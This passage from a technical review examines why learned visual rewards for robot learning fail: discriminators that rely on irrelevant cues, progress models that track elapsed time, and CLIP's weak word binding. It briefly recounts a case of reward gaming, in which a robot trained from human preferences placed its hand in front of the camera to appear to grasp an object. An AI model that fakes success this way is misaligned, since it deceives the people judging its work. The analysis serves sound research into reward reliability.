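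The experimenters also ran a "seeded" control, in which the agent's training attempts started from layouts taken from the demonstrations, so the layout no longer reliably identified the agent. GAIL with early stopping did much better, even though the final evaluation still used random layouts. This is the same kind of evidence as equalizing the pneumonia rates of the two hospitals, because in both cases removing the correlation reduced the failure.

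Memorized layouts are closer to overfitting than to a shortcut, like the rule that memorizes each picture of a star or moon and fails on new pictures from the same source. Another experiment by Żołna and colleagues fits the definition of a shortcut better. They changed the gripper in the demonstrations from light to dark, to imitate how scratches and wear change a real robot's appearance. A discriminator that relies on this colour would also recognize new demonstrations with the dark gripper, so testing it on held-out demonstrations wouldn't reveal the problem. GAIL with early stopping got worse at lifting despite the distorted images, while TRAIL outperformed the human demonstrators.

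Żołna and colleagues argue that general limits on a discriminator's complexity can't solve the problem, because it has to detect where the blocks are in order to reward lifting the red one. But one crude limit helped. When they gave the discriminator fixed, random image features and trained only a tiny network on top, it did reasonably well with the extra blocks. With early stopping added, it beat behaviour cloning, which copies the expert's actions directly and uses no discriminator. It still fell clearly short of TRAIL, and they conclude that random features make the irrelevant cues harder to use but don't remove them.

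A discriminator can be perfectly accurate and still give a poor reward. An oracle discriminator classifies every image correctly, giving a reward of 1 to expert images and 0 to the agent's images. Agents trained on this reward reached about half of TRAIL's return on the basic lifting task, and a return of less than 5 with the extra blocks. They could learn something only because the policy's training data also included the demonstrations, with their reward of 1.

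This error is also the opposite of the drawer error, because the memorizing discriminator gives low scores to successes, whereas Robometer gave high scores to failures. The robot can't raise its reward by matching the cue, since it can't repaint its gripper or choose the starting layout.

### Unlearning the first ten frames

TRAIL's extra constraint uses two constraining sets, one of expert images and one of agent images, chosen so that the discriminator can tell them apart only by irrelevant cues. Żołna and colleagues fill these sets with the first ten frames of each recording. The arm has barely moved by then, so the frames show the gripper's colour and the block layout but almost no sign of skill.

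The discriminator then maximizes

G(s_E, s_A) − 1[accuracy ≥ ½] × G(ŝ_E, ŝ_A)

Here G is the ordinary GAIL objective for a batch of images, s_E and s_A are ordinary expert and agent images, and ŝ_E and ŝ_A come from the constraining sets. The bracketed term is 1 when the discriminator classifies at least half of the constraining images correctly, and 0 otherwise. While it is 1, the minus sign reverses the objective for the constraining images, so training pushes the discriminator to misclassify them until its accuracy drops below half. The same network scores the later images, so a cue it unlearns on the early frames should also have less influence on those scores.

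Using anywhere from one to 20 early frames worked well on the two tasks tested. Performance declined gradually beyond that, probably because later frames begin to show the behaviour the discriminator is supposed to reward. Images of random movements, recorded in both the expert's and the agent's set-up, worked about as well as early frames, but recording them requires access to the expert's set-up, which may no longer exist.

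TRAIL's main advantage is that nobody has to list the irrelevant cues in advance. Żołna and colleagues also compared the methods on four tasks without any planted cue, including stacking blocks and inserting one block into another. TRAIL reached the demonstrators' level on all four, while GAIL with early stopping did worse on each and failed completely at insertion. The researchers take this to mean that discriminators find irrelevant cues even in a controlled simulation.

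The method assumes that the early frames contain the irrelevant cues and nothing relevant. A shadow that falls across the table only when the expert's arm is raised would not be in the constraining sets, so the discriminator could keep using it. Conversely, if the demonstrations of a drawer task began with the drawer slightly open, the constraint would teach the discriminator to ignore how far the drawer is open. Żołna and colleagues accept that suitable sets may be hard or impossible to construct if the irrelevant differences change over time, but add that sets covering only some irrelevant cues should still help. Without the distorted images, TRAIL's return with the extra blocks was only about 10, so the constraint also depends on them. All of these results come from simulation.

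### Features blind to viewpoint

*Third-Person Imitation Learning* (Stadie, Abbeel and Sutskever, 2017) describes an earlier method that tries to remove one known difference, the camera viewpoint, from the discriminator's features. The agent was meant to learn from an expert filmed from another angle. Stadie, Abbeel and Sutskever expected an ordinary discriminator to quickly pick up the difference in viewpoint and use it to identify the expert.

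The discriminator has a feature extractor, which turns an image into a list of numbers, and a classifier, which uses those numbers to decide between expert and non-expert behaviour. A second classifier uses the same numbers to predict whether the image shows the expert's environment or the learner's. During training, the second classifier's error signal passes back to the feature extractor with its sign flipped. As the second classifier gets better at recognizing the environment, the extractor learns to remove the information it uses. A weight λ sets the strength of the flipped signal.

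Stadie and colleagues also recorded unskilled behaviour in the expert's environment. Without those recordings, the labels for environment and skill would have been identical, so removing information about the environment would also have removed information about skill.

The method learned reasonable policies on three simple simulated tasks: moving a point to a target, reaching with a two-joint arm, and balancing a pendulum. The camera angle differed by about 40 degrees in the first two, and the pendulum's colour differed in the third. Without the flipped signal, performance was much weaker on all three. When λ was too low, the features still revealed the environment, and when it was too high, training destroyed information needed for a useful reward. The method failed on the pendulum task when the experimenters changed the camera angle, because the features trained to ignore viewpoint retained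 too little information.

Cetin and Celiktutan (2021), in *Domain-Robust Visual Imitation Learning with Mutual Information Constraints*, explain why removing all information about the environment from the learned features can prevent learning. All the demonstrations come from the expert's environment and all the attempts from the agent's. As long as the expert is better, progress on the task also indicates which environment the behaviour came from, so features that contain no information about the environment can't contain information about progress either. Stadie and colleagues' recordings of unskilled behaviour weaken this link, and their method penalizes information about the environment without forcing it to zero, which may be why it works at all.

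Cetin and Celiktutan therefore limit how much information the features can carry about the environment in two ways. For the demonstrations and the agent's attempts, the features must carry less than one bit. Telling two environments apart with certainty can take a full bit, so the discriminator can do better by also using signs of progress. For recordings where nobody is attempting the task, such as random movements in both environments, the limit is close to zero. The logic of this second limit is nearly the same as that of a constraining set, because differences between recordings are irrelevant when neither shows any skill.

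Żołna and colleagues tried Stadie and colleagues' approach on their robot tasks and found that it didn't adequately prevent the discriminator from using irrelevant cues. It also did badly in *Domain-Invariant Per-Frame Feature Extraction for Cross-Domain Imitation Learning with Visual Observations* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025), which compared it with a new method on tasks where the expert and the agent had different bodies. On a transfer from a simple pendulum to a pole on a cart, for example, it scored 4.7, while the new method scored 740. The new method also uses recordings of random behaviour from both environments, and it addresses an error that does produce false positives. When expert and random behaviour barely overlap, a discriminator can classify anything slightly different from random movement as expert. To counter this, Kim and colleagues multiply the discriminator's output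 by a second score, which they train to be higher for later frames of a demonstration.

### Changing what the discriminator sees

Several recent methods restrict the discriminator's input. The survey *Learning from Observation* (2025) describes discriminators that score individual patches of an image, and others that use learned features instead of pixels. Distorting the training images isn't always enough to keep the discriminator from relying on the scene. In *Visually Robust Adversarial Imitation Learning from Videos with Contrastive Learning* (2024), an agent whose discriminator was trained on distorted images scored 65 when the lighting differed from the expert's, while a method that also learned features unaffected by the distortions scored 895.

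Ramazzina, Giammarino and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Domain Randomization*, remove most of the appearance information from the video before learning begins. They compare consecutive frames and replace each pixel with +1 if it became clearly brighter, −1 if it became clearly darker, and 0 otherwise. The reward is the same −log(1 − D) as in GAIL. With a full visual mismatch between the expert's and the agent's scenes, their agent scored 898, close to the expert's score, while the 2024 method's learned features scored 203.

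This filter should help when the gripper is repainted, but probably less when the discriminator has memorized layouts. The method shifts one frame by a pixel before the comparison so that the edges of motionless objects stay visible, and a discriminator could therefore still detect where the irrelevant blocks lie. Ramazzina and colleagues also acknowledge that the method has trouble when appearance matters to the task, as it would if the robot had to lift the red block and leave the blue one.

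Zhu and Wang (2026), in *TAD*, go further by giving the discriminator no images. They trained a seven-billion-parameter robot policy to imitate a better one, while the discriminator saw only the positions of eight joints. The share of attempts that succeeded at some point rose from 26.2% to 76.6%. An earlier version, whose discriminator also saw the robot's actions, separated the two policies with 99.8% accuracy but produced no improvement. This resembles the oracle result, but the comparison isn't clean because the joint-position version didn't improve the policy either until Zhu and Wang raised the policy's learning rate.

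Joint positions don't show the colour of a gripper or the layout of a table, but they also don't show whether the robot has done its task of putting the object on the plate. Zhu and Wang note that similar joint positions can go with different outcomes. In one attempt, the robot put the object on the plate, then picked it up again and took it away. The restricted reward may not be the cause, because a policy that learned from the better policy's action probabilities, without a discriminator, also lost many of its successes before the end.

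*Online World Modeling Enables Real-World Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observation* (Han, Nemekhbold and colleagues, 2026) reports the best results on real robots. The robot learned to pick up and place an object in under 40 minutes, with 82% success, compared with 12% for behaviour cloning. The learned reward uses features trained to predict the consequences of the robot's actions, not to distinguish the robot from the expert. It also compares the demonstrations with all of the robot's past attempts, including the clumsy early ones. Like early stopping, using these past attempts should keep behaviour informative for longer.

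The 82% success rate is for the best saved version of the policy. The last version succeeded 68% of the time. On a block-pushing task, the success rate fell from 100% for the best version to 62% for the last. Han and colleagues associate such declines with the instability of adversarial training. A discriminator that had started relying on irrelevant cues would produce the same pattern, but so would other kinds of instability.

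A discriminator can also use a relevant cue and still be a poor reward. *KlaskTron-IL* (2026) tests imitation on the tabletop game Klask, using a discriminator that receives positions and actions instead of images. The discriminator's scores fell steadily as the player's peg moved away from the ball, so it had learned that good players stay near the ball. But its loss was about 0.68, barely better than the 0.69 it would get by assigning every example a probability of 0.5. The reward was nearly constant, and the agent played badly.

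## Progress rewards that follow elapsed time and the look of progress

A discriminator has to learn from the agent's own attempts, so it needs retraining for every new task. A progress reward can learn from successful videos alone, and one model can then score many tasks. Its labels take almost no effort to produce because they come from the order of the frames, but that order also correlates with many things unrelated to success.

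### From frame order to reward

VIP, the goal-image reward by Ma and colleagues, shows how much a model can learn from frame order. They trained it on part of Ego4D, a large collection of first-person videos of people doing everyday tasks. The videos contain no robots and no action labels.

Training takes a clip from a video and treats its last frame as the goal, whatever that frame shows. The network turns each frame o into a list of numbers, and d(o) is the distance between this list and the one for the goal frame. Training pushes the distances in a clip toward the rule

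d(oₜ) = 1 + γ d(oₜ₊₁),

with d = 0 at the goal and γ slightly below 1. If γ is 0.98, a frame one step before the goal should have a distance of 1, a frame ten steps before it 9.1, and a frame 50 steps before it 31.8. These targets depend only on how many steps remain. To use the model as a reward, an engineer supplies a goal image, and the robot earns d(oₜ) − d(oₜ₊₁) at each step, which is how much closer it got.

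Ma and colleagues gave VIP's reward to a planner that searches for good sequences of actions in a simulated kitchen. The planner succeeded in about 30% of runs, and in 44% when it could search more. With rewards from other pretrained image models, more search often made the results worse. For eight of the 12 kitchen tasks, VIP's reward from at least one camera angle correlated strongly with a hand-made reward computed from the simulator's true state. So frame order carries a lot of information about the task state. *TimeRewarder* (2025) similarly trains a network on expert videos to predict how far apart in time two frames are.

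### Door, hand and clock

Many newer models, like Robometer, learn the fraction of the video that has passed. For a successful video of T frames with instruction z, training minimizes

Σₜ (R(o₁…oₜ, z) − t/T)²,

where R is the model's score after seeing the first t frames. Suppose a robot opens a cabinet door in eight seconds. In a second, failed attempt, its hand slips off the handle after two seconds and carries on along the same path.

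| Frame | Elapsed time | Path of the hand | Door angle | Label |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Success, start | 0 s | 0 cm | 0° | 0 |
| Success | 2 s | 10 cm | 20° | 0.25 |
| Success | 4 s | 20 cm | 40° | 0.50 |
| Success | 6 s | 30 cm | 60° | 0.75 |
| Success, end | 8 s | 40 cm | 80° | 1 |
| Failure, end | 8 s | 40 cm | 20° | not in the training data |

A reward could be the time divided by 8, the length of the hand's path divided by 40, or the door's angle divided by 80. All three have zero error on the successful video, so training error can't be used to choose between them. On the last frame of the failed attempt, the time and hand rewards are both 1, while the door reward is 0.25.

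Real demonstrations vary in speed, so elapsed time predicts the label less accurately than it does here. But if a model receives a fixed number of evenly spaced frames from the whole video, a frame's place in the sequence determines the label exactly. VIP processes one frame at a time, so it can't use elapsed time or frame order, but it can still use visual signs of progress such as the hand's position.

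Labels based on elapsed time are sometimes wrong. *UR-VC* (2026) describes a robot whose grasp on a cloth slips, which wrinkles the cloth again. The label keeps rising, so training would penalize a reward that correctly fell. After a correction based on the cloth's visual state, 13.4% of frames showed a clear loss of progress over the next second or two. The corrected values still had a correlation of 0.98 with elapsed time, so a very high correlation does not rule out many setbacks.

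### Two ways to hide the clock

Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *ReWiND*, trained a reward on the loss above and tried to keep it from using the frame count. Their network takes the frames and the instruction as input, and it needs some information about frame order because a video of pushing can look like a video of pulling played backwards. The usual method gives every frame a position code, a set of numbers that marks its place in the sequence. Zhang and colleagues realized that the network could then "cheat" by reading progress from the codes, so they gave a code only to the first frame. This makes the frame count harder to infer, but the network may still be able to do so because the marked frame is a smaller share of a longer clip.

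They also trained the network on rewound video. They played a successful video of T frames up to frame i and then backwards for k frames, with labels that rose to i/T and then fell to (i − k)/T. In such a clip, a robot that has just grasped a cup appears to drop it. If the video has ten frames and the rewinding starts at the sixth and lasts for three, the clip is nine frames long but ends with a label of 0.3. A network that counts frames would get this label wrong, so each rewound clip is a cue conflict within the training data.

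Zhang and colleagues tested versions of the model on simulated tasks it had not trained on. They measured how consistently scores rose over time in successful videos, and how well average scores ranked failed, nearly successful and successful attempts.

| Version | Rank correlation with time, successful videos | Rank correlation with outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Code on first frame, rewound video | 0.79 | 0.82 |
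| Codes on all frames, rewound video | 0.85 | 0.71 |
| Code on first frame, no rewound video | 0.69 | 0.56 |

With codes on all frames, the model did better on the successful videos and worse at telling success from failure. A shortcut should have this effect, and Zhang and colleagues likewise suspect that the network had learned to predict rising rewards whatever the video showed. The outcome test used only six attempts per task, so the size of the difference is uncertain. On real robots, the complete system raised average success on five tasks from 12% to 68% in an hour of practice. But a person confirmed successes during that hour, and the policy received a bonus for them, so the improvement can't be attributed to the progress reward alone.

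Ma, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *Vision Language Models are In-Context Value Learners*, found the same problem in a model that had not been trained on progress labels. They showed Gemini 1.5 Pro, a general-purpose vision-language model from Google, 30 frames of a robot video and asked what percentage of the task was complete in each. When the frames were in order, the model tended to return steadily rising numbers, often regardless of the instruction or how well the robot was doing. The researchers call this a "short-cut solution" and suggest that it comes from the model's earlier training on ordered video, where the order of events may be a useful cue for writing captions and answering questions.

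Generative Value Learning (GVL) shuffles a video's frames before asking a model to score the progress in each. Only the first frame stays in place, because many videos are also physically plausible in reverse, and without it the model couldn't tell which way time runs. Scores rose about equally well in successful and failed attempts when the frames were in order. Shuffling made the two groups distinguishable, and GVL correctly classified 71% of attempts as successes or failures on six simulated two-armed tasks.

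Showing the model one frame at a time would hide elapsed time even more thoroughly, but it would also remove information the model needs. On one robot dataset, the average rank correlation between scores and frame order was 0.74 for GVL and −0.08 for single frames. Zhang and colleagues point out in their survey of progress rewards that when a robot has to move several objects, picking up the first can look almost identical to picking up the second. A progress reward therefore has to take account of what happened earlier without increasing just because time has passed.

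Shuffling also leaves the look of progress in place, because every frame still shows the hand and the objects.

### A measure that a clock can max out

Ma and colleagues introduced value-order correlation (VOC) along with GVL, and it has become a common test for progress rewards. It compares the order of the frames in time with their order when sorted by score. For n frames without ties, the usual formula for rank correlation is

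VOC = 1 − 6 Σ dᵢ² / (n(n² − 1)),

where dᵢ is the difference between frame i's places in the two orders. The result is 1 if every frame scores higher than the one before it, and −1 if every frame scores lower.

The reasoning behind VOC is that an expert's video advances from start to finish, so a good reward should rise throughout. But a reward can rise throughout without being good. A control that ignores the images and returns the elapsed fraction of the video gets a perfect VOC. Liang and colleagues, who surveyed 114 methods, ran this control, and it scored 1.000, higher than every real model they tested. They used ordinary correlation with elapsed time instead of rank correlation, but the control gets a perfect score on both.

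*Tracking Task Progress Through Errors and Recovery* (2026) points out that VOC can penalize correct rewards on videos with mistakes. Suppose a robot is 10%, 30% and 50% of the way through a task, drops the object and falls back to 20%, then recovers to 40%. A reward that outputs exactly these numbers has a VOC of 0.5, while one that only tracks elapsed time has a VOC of 1. *Beyond Monotonic Progress* (2026) therefore calculates VOC only on clean successes, and tests separately whether the score drops and rebounds when the robot has to retry.

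### Videos in which the cues come apart

Liang and colleagues built the RRM-Bench-1K benchmark to test whether scores follow the task state even when the usual cues do not. Its 1,117 videos show five kinds of real robot performing 52 tasks. Learned policies controlled the robots, so the failures were not staged. Annotators marked when each part of a task was completed, lost or regained, and a program turned these marks into a progress curve that can fall as well as rise.

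The benchmark has four suites, each of which separates something that should earn credit from a cue that normally accompanies it:

| Suite | What should earn credit | What can mislead | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Action and effect | The required effect | The right motion | The robot presses a switch, but it does not flip |
| Constraints | The right object, destination and order | A competent grasp and placement | The robot puts a product in the wrong basket |
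| Persistence | A result that still holds | A result achieved earlier | The robot shelves a book, then knocks over the shelf |
| Visibility | An outcome that the camera shows | A partial view | A wrist camera misses where the object lands |

The visibility suite concerns missing evidence, a separate cause of wrong scores. The other three suites contain cue conflicts, much like a star placed in the corner where moons usually appear.

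Liang and colleagues tested 27 evaluators. Of these, 19 were specialized reward models, seven were general-purpose vision-language models, and one returned probabilities over fixed answers. For most evaluators, the researchers checked one-second steps in which the true progress changed, and recorded whether the score moved in the same direction. Only 9.8% of these steps were setbacks, so a model that always predicts improvement is right nine times out of ten. They therefore report a separate F1 for setbacks,

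F1 = 2PR / (P + R),

where P is the share of predicted setbacks that are real and R is the share of real setbacks that the model detects. The table also gives Kendall's τ, which measures how well the final scores rank different attempts at the same task by how complete they are. VLAC-Cut and Flora-Rewarder are specialized reward models, and GPT-6.1 Sol is a general-purpose model that received whole videos in order.

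| Evaluator | VOC | Setback F1 | Ranking of attempts (τ) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clock only | 1.000 | 0 | 0 |
| Flora-Rewarder-27B | 0.915 | 0.252 | 0.572 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.898 | 0.366 | 0.695 |
| Robometer-4B | 0.832 | 0.214 | 0.473 |
| RoboReward-4B | 0.807 | 0.072 | 0.314 |
| GVL with Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.788 | 0.240 | 0.271 |
| VLAC-Cut-30B | 0.695 | 0.272 | 0.261 |

RoboReward-4B, whose training data included relabelled videos, has a VOC of 0.807 but detects only 4.4% of setbacks, which gives the F1 of 0.072. This weakness doesn't show in its VOC. The low F1 doesn't prove that RoboReward's reward follows elapsed time, though. The model returns one of five grades, a scale too coarse to register most one-second changes, and its output stayed the same on 73% of the steps, whereas a reward that followed elapsed time would keep rising.

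VOC gives some indication of how well a model detects setbacks, but it is unreliable. In 52 of 153 pairs of specialized models, the model with the higher VOC had the lower setback F1.

The benchmark tests more directly whether scores follow time. In 131 recorded attempts, the true progress fell at some point or the task ended unfinished. For 17 of the 27 evaluators, scores correlated more with elapsed time than with the task state in most of these attempts. This happened in 75% of the attempts for Robometer and 39% for GPT-6.1 Sol. The differences between the two correlations were small, with a median of at most 0.05 for every evaluator, because progress and time rise together for much of even a failed attempt. The results show that scores often follow time slightly more closely than the task state, but they don't show that the models ignore the task.

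Elapsed time cannot explain all of the errors. Liang and colleagues also drew a second progress curve, which gives lasting credit for each completed action whether or not its result survives. They looked at 922 steps where this curve rose but true progress did not. GPT-6.1 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5.5, each comparing two frames at a time, predicted improvement 9 to 10 percentage points more often on these steps than on steps where both curves were flat. Time passes equally in both cases, so the difference must come from what the frames show. Flora-Rewarder and VLAC-Cut did not predict improvement more often after completed actions, but they did predict it on 52% and 72% of the steps where true progress fell.

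Hiding the order of the frames also seems to help less than it did in 2024. With GVL's shuffled frames, Gemini 3.8 Flash had a setback F1 of 0.240. It reached 0.305 when it saw the frames in order, and 0.329 when it compared two neighbouring frames at a time. Frame order was not the only difference, because the prompts for the last two methods also told the model that elapsed time alone is not evidence of progress. Still, a plain warning and a newer model were enough to do better than shuffling.

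In *RoboValue*, Liu, Du and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in a separate set of 2,792 test recordings of two-armed robots performing 35 tasks. Models that scored well on forward progress could still respond poorly when a task went backwards, and in one example the progress score kept rising while the video played in reverse. They also recorded attempts in which the robot makes the same mistake and then ignores it, corrects it, or tries to correct it and fails. Even models that otherwise did well had trouble recognizing a successful correction. A reward that rises with any attempt at repair could teach a policy to imitate corrections without fixing the mistake.

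### Why a drop is easier to detect than a wrong placement

Evaluators detect some kinds of setback much better than others. In RRM-Bench-1K, 704 falls in true progress followed a drop or a failed release, and 54 followed a placement at the wrong destination. A model that often predicts setbacks will detect some of each kind by chance, so Liang and colleagues compared each model's detection rate with how often it predicted a setback anywhere.

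Every general-purpose model exceeded its own base rate by 10 to 36 percentage points after drops and failed releases, but none exceeded it by more than 4 points after wrong placements. These models detected 4% to 35% of the wrong placements when they compared neighbouring frames, and at most 6% when they were given whole videos.

When a robot drops an object, the gripper is suddenly empty and the object moves away from where the robot was taking it. That looks like a setback in almost any task, so a model can recognize it without using the instruction. But a wrong placement contains the same grasp, transport and release as a right one, so to detect it the model has to identify the destination in the instruction and check whether the object is there. In one video, a robot released a product into the wrong basket, and Claude Opus 5.5's score continued to full completion. The scores from several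 specialized models dipped at the release and then rose again, and only VLAC-Cut's score ended near zero.

The wrong drawer is an error of this kind, so Robometer's results here are surprising. It was one of the two models that responded most clearly to wrong placements, exceeding its base rate by 19 percentage points, though like every other specialized model it detected at most half of them. Liang and colleagues, a separate group that built Robometer, also show examples in which its progress score drops sharply after a spill and stays low when the robot does something other than the instructed task. These examples were selected, and 54 wrong placements are not many, but together they suggest that Robometer checks the instruction in some scenes and not in others.

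The models also responded more clearly when the robot achieved a result and then lost it than they did to other setbacks. Robometer detected 55% of these losses, 40 points above its base rate. VLAC-Cut, the best specialized model on setbacks overall, detected only 15%. All 66 losses come from seven attempts, so a few unusual scenes could change the ranking. In one attempt, a robot shelving books knocked the whole shelf off the table. Liang and colleagues plotted nine models' scores for this attempt. Five fell to 0.05 or below, while those of VLAC-Cut and another specialized model, PRIMO-R1, ended higher than before the accident.

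### Ranking whole attempts

The same models are much better at comparing finished attempts. For 28 tasks in which some attempts got further than others, Liang and colleagues picked the attempt that each model scored highest at the end. This was the most complete attempt in 85% of cases with GPT-6.1 Sol and 75% with Flora-Rewarder, compared with 44% for a random choice. But TOPReward did worse than chance, at 38%.

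Final scores also work well for filtering attempts. The top tenth of all attempts by Robometer's score were all full successes. For RoboReward, the figure was 93%, even though it detects setbacks poorly. In a random selection, 47% would have been full successes.

A clock can't explain these results, because it gives every finished video the same final score and so has a τ of zero. The better models must be using something in the images that differs between complete and incomplete attempts. That could be the task state or something that usually accompanies it, such as how many objects have left their starting places. Ranking attempts is also easier than following progress, because the final states of two attempts often differ a lot, while states one second apart may differ by a few centimetres.

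Ranking is harder in the constraint and action suites because their failures look like successes. Liang and colleagues measured what share of 34 such failures scored at least as high as the median full success on the same task. The share was 3% for Flora-Rewarder, 9% for Robometer, and 50% for VLAC-Cut. Although VLAC-Cut is the best of the specialized models at detecting setbacks, it is therefore one of the worst of them at rejecting convincing failures. Robometer's 9% represents only three attempts, and its rate is not similarly low on the simulated drawers.

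## When an error in a visual reward counts as a shortcut

A wrong score on a failed attempt can have several causes, and the score alone doesn't reveal which one is at work. Before calling such an error a shortcut, an investigator would want to establish four things:

1. The cue predicted the label in the training data.
2. The score follows the cue when the task state is held fixed.
3. The model is accurate on new data like the training data.
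4. Breaking the correlation in training reduces the error.

An error has to meet the first three conditions. The fourth adds support, and in hard cases it is the most useful evidence.

A model doesn't necessarily use a correlation in its data, and one network ignored the tag on the horse pictures. Testing whether a model relies on a cue therefore requires changing the cue while keeping the task state fixed. The drawer experiment comes close to this. Robometer's mean scores imply that the other failures averaged less than 0.3, compared with 0.61 for opening the wrong drawer. Opening a drawer therefore raises the score by more than 0.3, while opening the right one instead of the wrong one raises it by 0.03.

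A shortcut, unlike overfitting, gives high accuracy on new data similar to the training data. Without this condition, the discriminator's memorization of block layouts would count as a shortcut, because the seeded control reduced that failure too.

An error can count as a shortcut without a retraining test, because many users of a reward model can't retrain it, and a retrained model may switch to another cue. The test is still useful, because an error can meet the first three conditions even when the model could never have learned the intended rule. If retraining on better-balanced data reduces the error, the model was able to learn that rule at least in part.

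### A hand in front of the camera

In 2017, OpenAI and DeepMind trained agents using human judgments. A person watched two short clips and chose the one closer to the goal. The researchers fitted a reward model to these choices and trained the agent on its output. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a robot that was supposed to grasp objects but learned to put its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) explains that the raters saw the scene from a single viewpoint.

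This error comes from missing evidence, although it resembles a shortcut: a hand covering the object went with approval, and moving the hand there won approval without a grasp. If a real grasp and a near miss produce the same image o, any reward computed from the image gives both the same score, r(o). At best, the reward model can estimate how often such an image shows a real grasp, and rebalancing clips from that camera cannot improve on this. The raters lacked the evidence too, so they gave the model wrong labels, and it may have predicted their choices very accurately.

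The remedy supports this diagnosis. The researchers added thick white lines to the scene, which made it easy for the raters to judge depth, and did not need to change how often each behaviour appeared. With the lines in place, the same error could become a shortcut, because a reward model that still went by whether the hand covered the object would not be using depth information that the images now contained. A wrist camera that misses where an object lands also leaves out necessary evidence, so the first step there too is to get a better view.

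### Rewards that nobody trained

When an engineer uses CLIP as a reward without further training, any shortcut has to come from the images and captions CLIP was pretrained on, because there is no reward-training data. Rocamonde and colleagues tested how much the appearance of the scene matters by training their simulated humanoid to kneel under three conditions. A person judged 100 attempts and counted each as successful if the humanoid knelt for at least half of it.

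| Colours of robot and background | Camera | Successful attempts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original | Original, moves with the robot | 36% |
| More realistic | Original, moves with the robot | 91% |
| More realistic | Fixed, angled slightly down | 100% |

Colour has nothing to do with kneeling, so the reward clearly depended on something irrelevant. That doesn't make the error a shortcut, because nobody identified a cue that raises the score of a robot that isn't kneeling. CLIP may just have processed an artificial-looking scene poorly, as it probably did with the schematic mountain car. Moving the camera had a smaller effect on kneeling. Rocamonde and colleagues moved it because the original position could make some of their tasks impossible to evaluate, which is again a problem of missing evidence.

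They also tried to remove irrelevant content from the score. Let s be CLIP's vector for the image, g its vector for "a humanoid robot kneeling" and b its vector for "a humanoid robot", all of length 1. Let p be the point closest to s on the line through b and g. The reward is

R = 1 − ½ ‖αp + (1 − α)s − g‖².

Setting α to 0 gives the ordinary cosine reward, and setting it to 1 discards everything about the image except its position along the line from "robot" to "robot kneeling". For kneeling, the reward agreed better with human labels when α was above 0, which suggests that irrelevant content had been affecting the score. Intermediate values mostly worked better than 1, so the discarded part probably contained relevant information too. The improvement above α = 0 is some evidence that the score followed a cue, but it doesn't identify the cue.

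The size of the model mattered even more. With the largest CLIP model, the robot learned to kneel in every evaluated attempt, and with three smaller ones it never did. The largest model and two of the smaller ones had learned from the same images and captions, so the data can't explain why their results differed. The simpler explanation is that the smaller models lacked the ability, although a larger network might also weigh the same cues differently.

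Rocamonde and colleagues likewise suspect that CLIP can't distinguish crossed arms or hands on hips from ordinary standing. The robot succeeded in 0% of attempts at crossing its arms and 64% of attempts at putting its hands on its hips. It also never stood on one leg, but its simulated feet are round, so the pose may be physically impossible, in which case the reward didn't cause the failure.

### Connecting words with objects

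In the drawer experiment, Robometer may have been unable to connect "middle" with the right drawer. *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words* (Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues, 2022) tested this kind of connection with more than 50,000 pictures, each paired with a correct caption and a version with words swapped. For example, one picture had the captions "the horse is eating the grass" and "the grass is eating the horse". CLIP chose the correct caption 63% of the time for relations and 62% of the time for attributes, compared with 50% for guessing.

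CLIP is much better at its usual task of finding the caption that belongs to a picture. The wrong captions in a training batch mostly describe other things, so CLIP can identify the right one from its words and rarely needs their order. When Yuksekgonul and colleagues shuffled the words of every caption in two standard test sets, most models lost little accuracy. They call ignoring word order a "valid shortcut strategy".

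They then retrained CLIP with swapped captions among the wrong answers. Accuracy rose from 63% to 81% on relations and from 62% to 71% on attributes, so the case seems to meet the retraining condition as well. But many of the swapped captions are nonsensical or ungrammatical, which is itself a cue. *SugarCrepe* (Hsieh, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) tested two text-only models on the captions from existing tests, one that judges plausibility and one that judges grammar. Without the pictures, these models matched or beat the best of 17 CLIP models on nine of ten tasks. A retrained CLIP could therefore improve by learning to reject odd sentences. Hsieh and colleagues built a new test with fluent, plausible wrong captions and found that earlier tests had greatly overestimated the benefit of this retraining.

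The rival explanation is that CLIP lacks the ability. In *Is CLIP ideal?*, Kang, Song and colleagues (2025) offer a proof that no model of CLIP's type can both represent which objects are in a picture and track which attribute belongs to which object. The vector for a picture of two objects should be close to the vectors for those objects and far from all other object vectors. According to the proof, the best such vector is the sum of the two object vectors, scaled to length 1. If attributes add up in the same way, a red cube with a blue sphere gets the same vector as a blue cube with a red sphere.

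Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025), in *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally*, tested whether CLIP's vectors lose the information about which colour belongs to which shape. They trained simple linear classifiers to recover the colour of a given shape in artificial scenes with two coloured shapes. The classifiers were right 96% of the time from the picture's vector and 100% from the caption's, compared with 12% for guessing. As a control, they trained encoders to register colours and shapes without connecting them, and the classifiers then got 66% from pictures and 85% from captions. The result for pictures is more informative because it exceeds its control by a wider margin, though accuracy from pictures falls to around 60% in crowded scenes.

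So the information is there, but CLIP's comparison of picture and caption hardly uses it. Koishigarina and colleagues left CLIP unchanged and trained a single matrix A, which they applied to the caption's vector before the comparison:

score = f_image · A f_text

The wrong answers were again swapped captions. Accuracy in choosing the correct caption over the swapped one rose from 58% to 95%. This improvement can't come from spotting odd wording, since "blue cube and red sphere" is as fluent as "red cube and blue sphere".

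This result is hard to reconcile with a strict impossibility, because the new model also compares one vector per picture with one per caption. The likely explanation is that the proof requires the best possible position for each picture, whereas recognizing an object only requires its name to score higher than the wrong names. A vector can therefore be slightly away from the best position, and the difference can encode which colour goes with which shape. The matrix did make CLIP slightly worse at recognizing single objects, which is consistent with a trade-off.

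CLIP's error with colours is therefore probably a shortcut. This is less certain for positions such as "middle", because CLIP got only 56% of the spatial relations right in Yuksekgonul and colleagues' test, and the matrix improved spatial performance only when its training included spatial examples. The proof also doesn't apply to reward models that process the frames and the instruction together, so the drawer error could still be either a shortcut or a missing ability.

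### Noise, invisible changes and a coin

Random label mistakes are easier to rule out as shortcuts. Suppose raters give the wrong answer 10% of the time, whatever the clip shows. No cue predicts these mistakes, and with enough data a model will learn to score successes at 0.9 and failures at 0.1, so it still ranks successes above failures. The raters' mistakes about the robot hand were all in the same direction, so collecting more labels would only have reinforced the error.

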